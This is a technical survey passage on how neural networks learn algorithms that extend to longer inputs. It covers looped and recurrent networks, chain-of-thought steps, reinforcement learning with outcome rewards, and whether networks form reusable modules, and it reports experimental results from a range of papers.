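A recurrent network must update its state when a symbol arrives, because it cannot look at that symbol again later. This favours a single update that works at every step. A transformer can look back at the whole sequence, so it can wait and combine the symbols later, in a way that depends on how many there are.

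### Thinking for longer

An LSTM takes one step per input symbol, but some problems need many steps per symbol. A network can instead process the whole input at once and repeat the same block of layers, using the output of one pass as the input to the next. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues built such networks from convolutional layers in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021). These were later called *deep thinking networks*. They were trained on easy problems with a fixed number of passes and allowed more passes on hard ones.

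One task was to compute the running parity of a bit string. After training on 32-bit strings, a recurrent network with an effective depth of 44 layers scored 31% on 40-bit strings, and an ordinary network of the same depth scored 25%, so sharing weights alone made only a modest difference. With extra passes, recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 passes solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% with five extra passes. To decide when to stop, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the output from the pass with the highest confidence.

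Too many passes ruined the answers, though. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this *overthinking* and made two changes to prevent it. The first, *recall*, gives the block the original problem $x$ on every pass, along with its previous output $\phi_{k-1}$:

$$\phi_k = r(\phi_{k-1}, x).$$

The second is a *progressive loss*. Training runs the block for a random number of passes, treats the result as a new starting point, and optimizes the network to reach the answer after another random number of passes. The network therefore can't rely on the pass number, which would be a coordinate in He and Wu's sense.

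With both changes, a network trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 passes, while the older design solved none. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks with recall alone solved 83%, and networks with both changes solved 97%. The networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201. They appeared to settle on a *fixed point*, an output that further passes leave unchanged, so they needed no stopping rule. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's working state with one from a different maze, the network still solved the maze in its input.

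These are some of the largest extrapolations from ordinary gradient training, but the string task is easier than it sounds because its target contains the parity after every bit, the same information as in aligned chain of thought. The mazes were labeled only with the finished path, not with intermediate states, so they are better evidence that a network can find its own procedure. *DART* (2026) continues this work by changing only the training, on the grounds that wrong solutions greatly outnumber right ones.

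### Looped transformers

In 2018, Dehghani and colleagues applied the same idea to transformers with the Universal Transformer, which repeats one block and learns when to stop. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that looping a transformer a fixed number of times does not remove the depth limit, so the number of passes has to grow with the problem.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, tied the number of passes to the input length. For parity, each pass can shift the input one place to the right and XOR it with a running answer, so $n$ bits take $n$ passes. The training data contained only questions, answers and the number of passes. An example that needs ten passes does not show what the ninth pass should produce, but the same block also has to finish shorter examples in nine passes. This encourages the block to learn a step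 that works at any point in the procedure.

After training on inputs of up to 20 bits, the looped transformer was almost perfect on inputs of more than 40. It also handled addition and copying on inputs ten symbols longer than those in training, where ordinary next-symbol prediction failed. Feeding in the original input on every pass generally helped, as it had for deep thinking networks. At test time, the user can supply the number of passes or let the network stop where it is most confident. Stopping by confidence worked less well when applied to single inputs on tasks where the output kept changing after the answer appeared.

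*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know how many steps each training example takes by drawing the number of passes at random, between two and eight. The task was to follow chains of facts stored in the weights, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". An ordinary transformer may store the fact about John Lennon's spouse only in an early layer, so it can't use that fact after a later layer identifies Lennon as the performer. A looped transformer can use any stored fact on every pass. Looped transformers learned to combine two facts even when neither had been combined with any other fact in training, whereas an ordinary transformer of equal effective depth never did.

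A model trained on chains of up to 12 facts reached 19 when it could make more passes. Very long runs again lowered its confidence in the right answer, although randomizing the number of passes slowed the decline. Supplying the input on every pass fixed this problem for mazes but not here. Kohli and colleagues stopped the network once its output was confident and no longer changing much. Checking only for small changes often stopped it too early.

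*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a task almost identical to the cups example in the depth argument, with five people swapping coloured balls. The models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final arrangement as the target. On 11 to 19 swaps, a looped transformer got 90.6% of the arrangements entirely right, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary transformer that used about the same computation in training. On 20 to 40 swaps, the looped transformer got 4.6% right and the ordinary one got none. A larger looped model got 99.4% right on 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% on 20 to 40, but was near chance beyond 40.

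Data format mattered about as much as looping. Adding absolute positions lowered the looped model's score on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a short sentence instead of a single symbol, the model scored 0.3% with positions and failed to learn even the training lengths without them.

| Network | Passes in training | Passes at test | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
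|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deep thinking networks | fixed | most confident pass | 32 bits | over 90% at up to 44 bits |
| With recall and progressive loss | random, up to 30 | any large number | 32 bits | 97% at 512 bits |
| Looped, passes tied to length | one per bit | one per bit | 20 bits | nearly perfect beyond 40 bits |
| Looped, random passes | 2 to 8 | more than in training | 12 facts | up to 19 facts |
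| Looped, larger swap tracker | one per swap | one per swap | 10 swaps | 35.1% at 20 to 40 swaps |

### What goes wrong in a long run

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined how the two kinds of looped transformer work internally. The input contained only a starting entity and a chain of relations to follow, so the network had to learn in training which entity each relation leads to. The transformer whose number of passes is tied to length keeps the current entity at one fixed position and moves its attention along the chain. The transformer with a random number of passes moves the entity from position to position.

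In the second kind, information can remain in the network but become unusable. When an entity had just been computed, it supported the next step with a score of 0.650. After further passes, the entity was still readable 96.9% of the time, but the score had dropped to 0.038. Adding one fixed vector to the stale state restored the score to 0.698. In the first kind, the state at the fixed position deteriorated on long inputs. Replacing that state in a run of length 30 with the state from a run of length 20 raised next-step accuracy from 5.5% to 83.6%.

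Neither network reliably corrects its own mistakes, so errors accumulate over a long run, as they do across the columns of a long sum. The state also got worse with depth, so accuracy can fall faster than it would if the error rate per step were constant.

Settling on a fixed point works for mazes because a solved maze stays solved, but it doesn't suit every task. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of cellular automata, grids whose cells update repeatedly by a local rule. A model of a cellular automaton has to keep changing its state while keeping it accurate. A stabilising method that scales the network's internal signals still carried over to this task, and a model using it reached a depth of 60 in every run when its training included sequences of repeated steps.

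A correct answer on a long input doesn't prove that the network went through the expected steps, either. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks updates a number by $s_k = s_{k-1}x_k + 1 \pmod M$. If $M = 30$ and $x_k = 15$, the result is 1 for every even $s_{k-1}$ and 16 for every odd one, so the network only needs to keep track of whether $s_{k-1}$ is even or odd. Both networks extrapolated more often when $M$ was composite, which allows such shortcuts, than when it was prime. In several of the successful cases, the earlier intermediate numbers were hard to find in the network.

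### Small recurrent networks for puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) drew wide attention to recurrence. Its model, HRM, has 27 million weights, far fewer than a large language model. One of its benchmarks is ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. HRM consists of two small transformers, a fast one for details and a slow one for planning. An outer loop feeds their states back for up to 16 rounds, and each round is trained to produce the right answer. The designers attributed the model's performance to the two-level structure of fast and slow transformers, which they based on the brain.

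ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested that explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 2% on the harder second version. An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training setup, came within about five percentage points of HRM on the public puzzles. The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but given only one round at test time still beat a model trained with one round by over 15 points.

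HRM's scores also depended on its training data, which included the worked examples, but not the test answers, of the puzzles it was tested on. Training on those puzzles alone still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Each puzzle also had its own learned label, so the model could not attempt a puzzle whose label it had not seen in training. The scores are therefore weak evidence that HRM learned general procedures.

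Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then removed the hierarchy. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one two-layer network, which repeatedly updates a set of working notes and then revises its proposed answer. With seven million weights, it scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. The effects of individual choices are clearest on difficult sudokus, with 1,000 training puzzles:

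| Model | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with fewer repetitions | 73.7% |
| TRM, gradient through the last steps only | 56.5% |

The largest drop in this table comes from changing the training while keeping the architecture the same. HRM computed gradients only through its last two steps, which is justified if the state has reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that the state usually had not reached one, and instead computed gradients through a full cycle of updates. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence rather than hierarchy. These results don't test length generalisation, since every sudoku has 81 cells.

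### Slow training and poor recall

Recurrence suits these tasks well, but most language models use transformers, partly because they train faster. An LSTM has to finish each step before it starts the next, even in training, whereas a transformer can train on all positions at once. Another reason is that a recurrent state has a fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long input. This is probably why the LSTM of Ebrahimi and colleagues did so badly when it had to read the whole input before writing out its steps. For sums of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, it needed 68,100 examples in that format and only 80 in the aligned one.

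*State-space models* address the first problem by making the update linear. In the dense version, each input $x_t$ selects a matrix that multiplies the state:

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}.$$

Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can combine the matrices in pairs, as with the permutations above, and get through a long sequence in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For parity, let the state be $(1,0)$ for even and $(0,1)$ for odd. An input of 0 leaves it alone, and an input of 1 swaps its entries:

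$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Five cups need 5 × 5 matrices of the same kind.

The widely used models, including Mamba, save computation by using diagonal matrices, which scale each entry of the state separately. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, so one such layer cannot represent swaps whose order matters. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) shows that with a fixed number of stacked layers, these models still have circuit limits like the transformer's. In the sharing experiments, Mamba was only slightly better than the transformer with outcome or aligned supervision, and much worse than the LSTM and the dense model.

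Dense matrices restore state tracking and still allow parallel training, but combining two of size $d \times d$ by the usual method takes $d^3$ multiplications, compared with $d$ for diagonal ones. Recall is also still limited, because the state has a fixed size.

Looped transformers have the opposite strengths. They can look up any input symbol on every pass, but the passes must run one after another, and training through many of them takes a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues suggest computing gradients only for the later passes, which may reduce accuracy. TRM does something similar by training through only the last of its three cycles per round, and it still solved 87.4% of the sudokus. Training through only the last steps of that cycle reduced its score to 56.5%.

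## Does writing out the steps do the same job?

A looped transformer gets more passes by sending its internal state through the same layers again, while a transformer language model gets them by generating text. On each pass it produces one *token*, a symbol or short piece of text, appends it to the input and runs again. If it writes intermediate results before its answer, later passes can use them. These written steps are called a *chain of thought* or a *scratchpad*. Writing them doesn't change the layers or their connections, so the stepwise behaviour has to come from what the model learned to write.

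### Each written symbol is another pass

Take the parity of 0010100. A model that answers at once must combine all seven bits in a single pass. A model that keeps a running result writes one state per bit:

| Input bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written state | even | even | odd | odd | even | even | even |

Each state depends only on the previous state and the next bit, so each pass only has to apply the four-entry parity table. Writing the state as a word such as "odd" also prevents small numerical errors from carrying over to the next step, much like the discrete states of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova.

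The benefit could come from the content of the steps or just from the extra computation they allow. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a version of the cups problem with 60 possible arrangements of five objects. Small transformers that learned to write the current arrangement after every instruction scored 100% at every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced these written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing. Filler lets a transformer compute at more positions in parallel but doesn't give it more sequential steps.

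Skipping steps did not work either, as models that wrote the arrangement only at regular intervals stayed at chance. Models that wrote no steps kept track of about 8 instructions with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though training gave them the correct running arrangement as a target at every position.

### Why written steps are easier to learn

Written steps also make training easier. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues explained this with the *globality degree* of a task, which is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with how often each symbol occurs in the input, predict the answer noticeably better than chance. If the task is to compute the parity of $k$ particular bits in a string of at least $2k$ bits, any $k-1$ of those bits reveal nothing about the answer, so the degree is $k$.

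Abbe and colleagues conjectured that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if this degree stays constant as inputs grow. They called this limit the *globality barrier* and proved it, under some technical assumptions, for one problem about cycles in graphs. If the model writes out a running result, the degree for parity drops to 2, whatever $k$ is. But the steps have to be supplied in training. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the barrier remains if a model has space to write but no targets for what it writes there, and they proved this too for the cycle problem. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a learning guarantee for the parity of all the bits in a string, which is favourable with written steps and much weaker without them.

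A model may learn steps that work within the training range but fail beyond it, as happened with the transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues. Abbe and colleagues isolated one cause when they trained a transformer to decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected by writing out the path from one of them. All graphs had 24 nodes, so the test inputs were no longer than the training inputs, but the paths took 6 steps in training and 12 in testing. The model quickly reached perfect accuracy on the training paths but failed on the longer ones, because it had learned the usual number of steps along with the steps themselves.

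Their remedy was the *inductive scratchpad*. A special token separates the states, attention can reach only the question and the latest state, and the software renumbers the positions so that every step looks like the first. The model then has to learn a single function $g$ that turns the question $Q$ and the current state into the next state:

$$s_{i+1} = g(Q, s_i).$$

This is almost how a recurrent network updates, except that the model can reread the question at every step, as in the deep thinking networks with recall. After training on up to 30 bits, the model computed parity on 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed. For addition, it generalized from 10 digits to 18 with a format that puts random spaces between the digits. With a less natural format, which shifts the operands at each step, it generalized from 4 digits to 26, more than six times the training length. None of the earlier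 methods in the comparison had gone beyond three times. The method also restricts attention and renumbers positions, so these gains did not come from the written format alone.

### Any computation, but at which lengths?

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm by reading and writing one cell of an unlimited tape at a time, following a finite table of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can simulate such a machine, using about as many written steps as the machine takes. But Abbe and colleagues proved that if the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer still can't go beyond TC⁰, the class of constant-depth circuits that limits a single pass.

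These results are about expressivity. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues asked which chains a transformer could learn from short examples and then continue correctly on long ones. They used C-RASP, the language of counting programs used to predict which rules transformers extend to longer inputs. They proved that, with a finite alphabet and standard positional encodings, a chain in C-RASP can solve only problems in TC⁰, however long the chain is. So writing out steps doesn't take a transformer past the limit of a single pass if the solution must also work at greater lengths.

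The proof adapts the earlier argument about Alice and Bob. Alice now has the whole input, of length $N$, and Bob has to write the chain. He again needs only a few counts from her, with a total size proportional to $\log N$ bits, so the number of possible messages grows only polynomially with $N$. A constant-depth circuit can compute the counts and then use a table of all possible messages to look up the answer that Bob's chain would eventually reach.

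Composing permutations of five objects is probably outside TC⁰. If it is, the theorem implies that no chain with a fixed alphabet will extend to every length, although transformers learned such chains perfectly at fixed lengths in the experiment with 60 arrangements. This prediction applies to the idealised training procedure of Huang and colleagues, so chains may still extend somewhat in practice.

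### Signposts and changes of value

Copying and finding the latest value cause the trouble. A chain often has to repeat parts of the input or of earlier steps, and if the same symbols occur in several places, the network cannot determine its position from the nearby symbols. A Turing machine may overwrite a cell many times, and only the most recent entry matters, but a counting program has no general way to pick out the most recent match.

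Kraus and colleagues solved the copying problem by giving each tape cell its own *signpost token*. The signpost appears beside the cell's symbol in the input and again whenever the chain returns to that cell, so the network can find the cell by matching tokens at any distance. Index hints label the digits of a sum in the same way.

To solve the retrieval problem, the chain records changes instead of values, for example "0 → 1" instead of "1". For each symbol $a$ that a cell might contain, the network can then calculate a balance:

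$$B_a = [\text{1 if the cell began with } a] + (\text{changes into } a) - (\text{changes out of } a).$$

Only the current symbol in a cell has a balance of 1. Suppose a cell starts with 0, then changes to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again. The symbol 1 was absent at the start, written twice and replaced once, so its balance is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The symbol 0 was present at the start, written once and replaced twice, so its balance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Counting is therefore enough to find the current symbol, whatever the order of the entries.

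With both changes, and a supply of signposts that grows with the input, the chain can simulate any Turing machine, and the idealised training procedure finds a solution that works at longer lengths. Simulating a one-tape machine takes four tokens per step, plus the output. A real model has a fixed vocabulary, but its input length is also limited, so half as many signposts as positions is enough. Training examples start from a randomly chosen signpost, so high-numbered ones appear even in short inputs.

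### The same network with different steps

Kraus and colleagues then trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of up to 30 symbols or operations and tested them on up to 60. For parity, they compared the running result in the table above with a trace that records only changes. For 0010100, the second trace is "even, odd, even". The model starts with "even" and keeps alternating until it has written one more state than there are 1s in the input. This only requires comparing two counts, whereas for the running result the model has to find the bit for each state, at a distance that depends on the length of the string.

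Models with the same architecture failed on longer strings when they wrote out the running result, but stayed accurate up to 60 bits when they wrote out the trace of changes. This is unusually clean evidence that supervision and data format can supply a bias towards a rule that extends to longer strings. The bias is fairly specific, because whoever designs such a trace must already know that parity changes at every 1.

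Signposts greatly improved results on Boolean formulas such as NOT (false AND true). But the signposts in the input also marked which parts of the formula each operator applies to, so the people who prepared the data had already worked out its structure. On sequences of swaps among five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes of value improved the results further. In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, signposts mainly reduced copying errors, and recording changes reduced errors in updating the state, as the theory predicts.

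These results come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse. When models were trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run with both modifications generalised, and Kraus and colleagues suspect that the models needed more training. Signposts also helped pretrained models without further training. Three language models with 7 to 70 billion weights generally did better on long formulas and swap sequences when the prompt contained five worked examples with numbers as signposts.

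Supervised steps can shape a model's internal computation even after it stops writing them out. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses training on a parity problem whose partial results form a tree. Training starts with targets for all the partial results and removes them in stages. The final model answers in one pass and computes one level of the tree in each layer, so the number of layers still limits how deep the tree can be.

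### Broad tasks and deep tasks

Longer chains can also fail in more places. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write out a proof with models that answer immediately. Their dataset contains over 23 million statements of propositional logic, each with a formal proof of whether it is true or false. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements that need longer proofs.

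They varied the *breadth* of the task (the number of different statements of a given size) and its *depth* (the number of steps in a proof). Models that wrote proofs usually did better on broad, shallow sets, such as the one containing all kinds of statement, while models that answered immediately did better on narrow, deep sets. The gap reached 50 percentage points for a model with seven billion weights on variants of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

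Proofs of the pigeonhole statements can be exponentially long, so a model that answers in one pass is presumably relying on some regularity of this narrow set rather than on better reasoning. Models that wrote out proofs generally gave fewer wrong true-or-false answers, but on deep problems they often kept writing and never reached an answer.

Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer. The task has $B$ separate chains of $D$ symbols, and the model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. It is trained on nearby pairs and tested on distant ones. Accuracy on distant pairs fell in proportion to $1/B^2$ without written steps, but did not fall when the model was given a trace listing the symbols of a chain. They attribute this to inductive bias, since training with the trace favours a solution that works equally well for near and distant pairs. However, the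 trace was a disadvantage as chain length increased. A model four times as wide could handle chains four times as long without a trace, but only twice as long with one, because the relevant symbol is harder to pick out of a long trace.

In both experiments, the researchers fixed the traces in advance, and the models that wrote steps had to imitate them. A model without a fixed trace to imitate might write shorter steps or stop sooner.

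### What if nobody shows the steps?

In *reinforcement learning* with outcome rewards, a model writes its own chains of steps, and a program checks only the final answers. Training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to specify what a good step looks like, but the model has to produce some successful chains before training can reinforce them.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) first trained transformers on 50-bit parity problems. Just a quarter of the examples included the running result, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the models' accuracy was still at chance when they always chose the most likely next token. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% almost immediately, and the typical response grew from one token to 50.

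The models had in fact learned the steps during ordinary training, but seldom used them. Let $p$ be the share of examples with written steps. The model can't predict parity in one pass, so its short answers are right half the time. Its first token equals the first bit either because it has begun a chain, with probability $p$, or because a short answer happens to match, with probability $(1-p)/2$. Stopping there is the likelier choice unless $p$ exceeds 1/3, which is also the threshold found in the experiments. If training keeps only correct outputs, the share of long ones becomes

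$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)},$$

so one round raises a share of 1/4 to 2/5, past the threshold. Reinforcement learning here amplified steps that the data had already demonstrated. When it began too early, before the model had learned those steps well, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

Models can also learn a procedure without demonstrations of that task. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies a graph made of two separate chains. Given a starting node, the model must name the last node of its chain. A one-layer transformer with a slight initial preference for moving forward provably learns to walk along the chain node by node, and this extends to longer distances. The proof requires enough easy examples, which start near the end of a chain. If every example is long, a weak model will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere, after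 which it is equally likely to finish at the end of either chain. Improving a single step then hardly changes the reward, so learning takes exponentially long.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, agreed with this. The problems were systems of arithmetic equations, and the test used only problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
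|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row shows real extrapolation. The architecture and reward were the same in all three cases, so the inductive bias came from the mixture of easy and hard examples. Training only on very easy problems also failed. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, the model traced the chain back and then calculated forward along it in 98 of 100 correct solutions, although nobody had rewarded that method.

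Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a more general condition. They assume that the model already has all the individual operations and has to learn which to use at each step. For a particular operation at a particular step, they define

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model uses this operation})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model uses another})}.$$

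Training makes the operation more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the right operations have a clear advantage throughout, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. Otherwise, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence.

The advantage can disappear on parity. If a model guesses the last few states, its final answer is right half the time even if every earlier state was correct, so $\rho$ is 1 for those earlier steps. Short strings avoid this because fewer steps can go wrong. A better starting model also helps because it is more likely to finish correctly after a good first step. This fits Abbe and colleagues' conjecture that unsupervised scratchpads do not help a transformer trained from scratch. All the successes above began with a model that could already take some useful steps.

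It is less clear whether discovered steps generalise better than demonstrated ones. In 2025 Chu and colleagues popularised the idea that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' supervised training did not include long chains of thought, so they were partly comparing different kinds of data.

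*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with training on optimal demonstrations, using models that reason by drawing a sequence of images. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts matched or beat the demonstrations in most settings. On one task, a model with 130 million weights scored 84.6% after reinforcement learning and 39.0% after training on demonstrations. On another task, which involved evaluating expressions, reinforcement learning increased the average number of images from 3.36 to 4.01. The model learned to take smaller steps than those in the demonstrations, and it made fewer errors in each step.

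## Do networks need separate modules, and do modules form by themselves?

A written step gives a model another pass through its weights, but doesn't determine which weights it uses for each operation. A model that adds twice in one solution may use the same adder both times, or it may have learned two. If it has two, the examples that train one don't improve the other. Fujisawa and Kanai suspected that reusable modules would need their own inductive bias.

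### Specialisation and reuse

"Modular" can describe how a network is connected or what its parts do. A network is *structurally* modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. A *functional module* is a subset of weights that performs one identifiable function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) points out that functional modularity is harder to measure than structural modularity, because one has to show that the parts carry out separate functions.

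*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) divides functional modularity into two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different weights for different functions, and it *reuses* its modules if it applies the same weights wherever the same function occurs. Specialisation protects what a network has already learned, since later changes to its multiplication module don't alter its addition module. Reuse reduces the training data needed and can widen the range of inputs a module is trained on. For example, if training includes both a × b and (c + d) × e, with a, b, c and d from the same range, a shared multiplication module is also trained on the sums c + d, which can be larger than any value of a or b.

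Correct answers alone may not show whether a network reuses anything. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might understand them all by knowing the twenty words and a rule for combining them, and another by memorising 100 separate meanings. To tell the speakers apart, one can introduce a new name in a single sentence and see who understands it with the other nine predicates. One can also look inside the speaker, which is practical with a neural network.

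### How a mask finds a module

The method of Csordás and colleagues starts from a network that has learned a whole task, such as adding and multiplying. They freeze its weights and choose one function to look for, say addition. Each weight $w_i$ gets a switch $b_i$, which keeps the weight if it is 1 and removes it if it is 0. An adjustable number $l_i$ sets the probability that the switch is on:

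$$w_i' = b_i\,w_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \sigma(l_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}.$$

Every switch starts with a probability of 0.9. Training then uses only additions, draws the switches at random, and changes the $l_i$ to reduce

$$\text{error on additions} + \alpha \sum_i l_i.$$

The second term pushes all the switches towards off, so a weight tends to be kept only if it is necessary for the additions. A two-position switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method calculates gradients as though the switch moved smoothly. At the end, the weights with a probability above one half form the module. Inverting the mask removes only these weights.

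The method analyzes weights rather than units because a unit can simply pass a signal along. Two computations may share a unit but use different weights.

In the first test, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The modules for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle, which suggests some specialisation, though it was far from complete. When Csordás and colleagues removed the addition module from a feedforward network, its accuracy fell to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing the addition module from an LSTM left it unable to do either operation.

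### One adder or two?

The second experiment tested whether networks reuse a module. A network received four numbers a, b, c and d and had to output a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each pair had its own input and output units. The operation and the range of numbers were the same for both pairs, so one adder would have been enough. Feedforward networks processed the pairs in separate passes, since one set of weights cannot handle two sums at once. The table gives accuracy after removing each module, averaged over ten runs. Chance accuracy is 1%.

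| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice. An LSTM that received the two pairs one after the other, and so could easily have reused one adder, gave nearly the same result.

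The pairs enter and leave through different units, so removing the connections at either end would disable one sum and spare the other even if the middle layers were shared. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the inverted mask on the middle layers only. Without the middle weights for a + b, the LSTM scored 97% on c + d and 16% on a + b. The feedforward network scored 62% on c + d and 7% on a + b, so its two adders were less independent than they appear in the table.

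In another variant, the researchers left the first and last layers entirely unmasked, and networks that had lost either middle module scored around 90% on both sums. Apparently these networks had more than one way of adding, and a mask finds one sufficient set of weights rather than the only one. The researchers had no explanation for this.

To check that the method can detect sharing where it exists, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other. This made the pairs indistinguishable to the middle layers, where the masks then overlapped almost perfectly.

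Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason networks share so few weights between tasks. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under one scrambling of the pixels after another. Changing the first layer was enough to undo each scrambling, so the later layers could have stayed the same. Yet the masks, which mark the weights used for each task, shared less than 20% of their weights while free weights remained, and shared more only once the network was full. Starting the masks with a preference for weights already in use produced much more sharing, but this required knowing in advance that the tasks should share.

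### Why a second adder is easier to learn

Csordás and colleagues offer a possible explanation. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring a and b to the adder's inputs, later bring c and d to the same inputs in the same form, and send each result to the right output. They call this *routing*, and call what the adder does *transforming* the data. An ordinary network can move a number only by multiplying it by weights, which generally also changes how the number is represented. Moving data unaltered requires weights with a special structure, which training rarely finds. If the network learns addition separately for each sum, it doesn't have to route both pairs to the same adder.

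If this is right, networks should also have trouble applying a known rule to a new word. The researchers tested this on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice". They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, so both networks could do the whole task. They then trained masks on a subset that includes "jump" alone and combinations such as "walk twice", but no combination with "jump". A network with a general rule for "twice" would need no other weights for "jump twice". Yet the masked networks did much worse on the "jump" combinations, so the masks had removed weights needed only for those combinations. In the LSTM, the masks removed almost half of the last-layer weights for the output "jump".

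A transformer trained on school mathematics behaved similarly. In sorting, differentiation and three other topics, the weights that were enough to solve easy problems were not enough to solve hard ones.

### Do built-in modules help?

Designers can avoid the question of whether modules form by building them in, and some, like Leon, also set the modules' operations by hand. More often, the architecture provides several small networks and training has to assign work to them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested how well this works by training about 20,000 models on artificial data with known rules. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers and a label $c$ that selects one of $R$ rules:

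$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

Other versions used rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks. Every modular model had exactly as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32. The models differed in how much of the assignment the designers supplied:

| Model | How it chooses among modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | one large network, no modules |
| Modular | learns the choice from the numbers and the label |
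| Modular-op | learns the choice from the label alone |
| GT-Modular | receives the correct choice, one module per rule |

Two things can go wrong with a learned choice. Modules can *collapse*, which means that some do little or nothing while others take on several rules. If $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does, the worst-case measure is

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

The collapse score is 0 if all modules are used equally and 1 if any module is never active. With four rules and shares of 25%, 25%, 50% and 0%, it is 1. Modules can also fail to specialise when all of them are active. For example, choosing modules at random causes no collapse, but every module then contributes to every rule.

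The model with the correct assignment did best in most comparisons, both on familiar kinds of data and on inputs with a wider spread or a different length. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Models that learned the assignment usually beat the monolithic network, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic network was sometimes better. Collapse and poor specialisation became worse as the number of rules grew. Even models that chose modules from the label alone had these problems, although the label contained all the information they needed.

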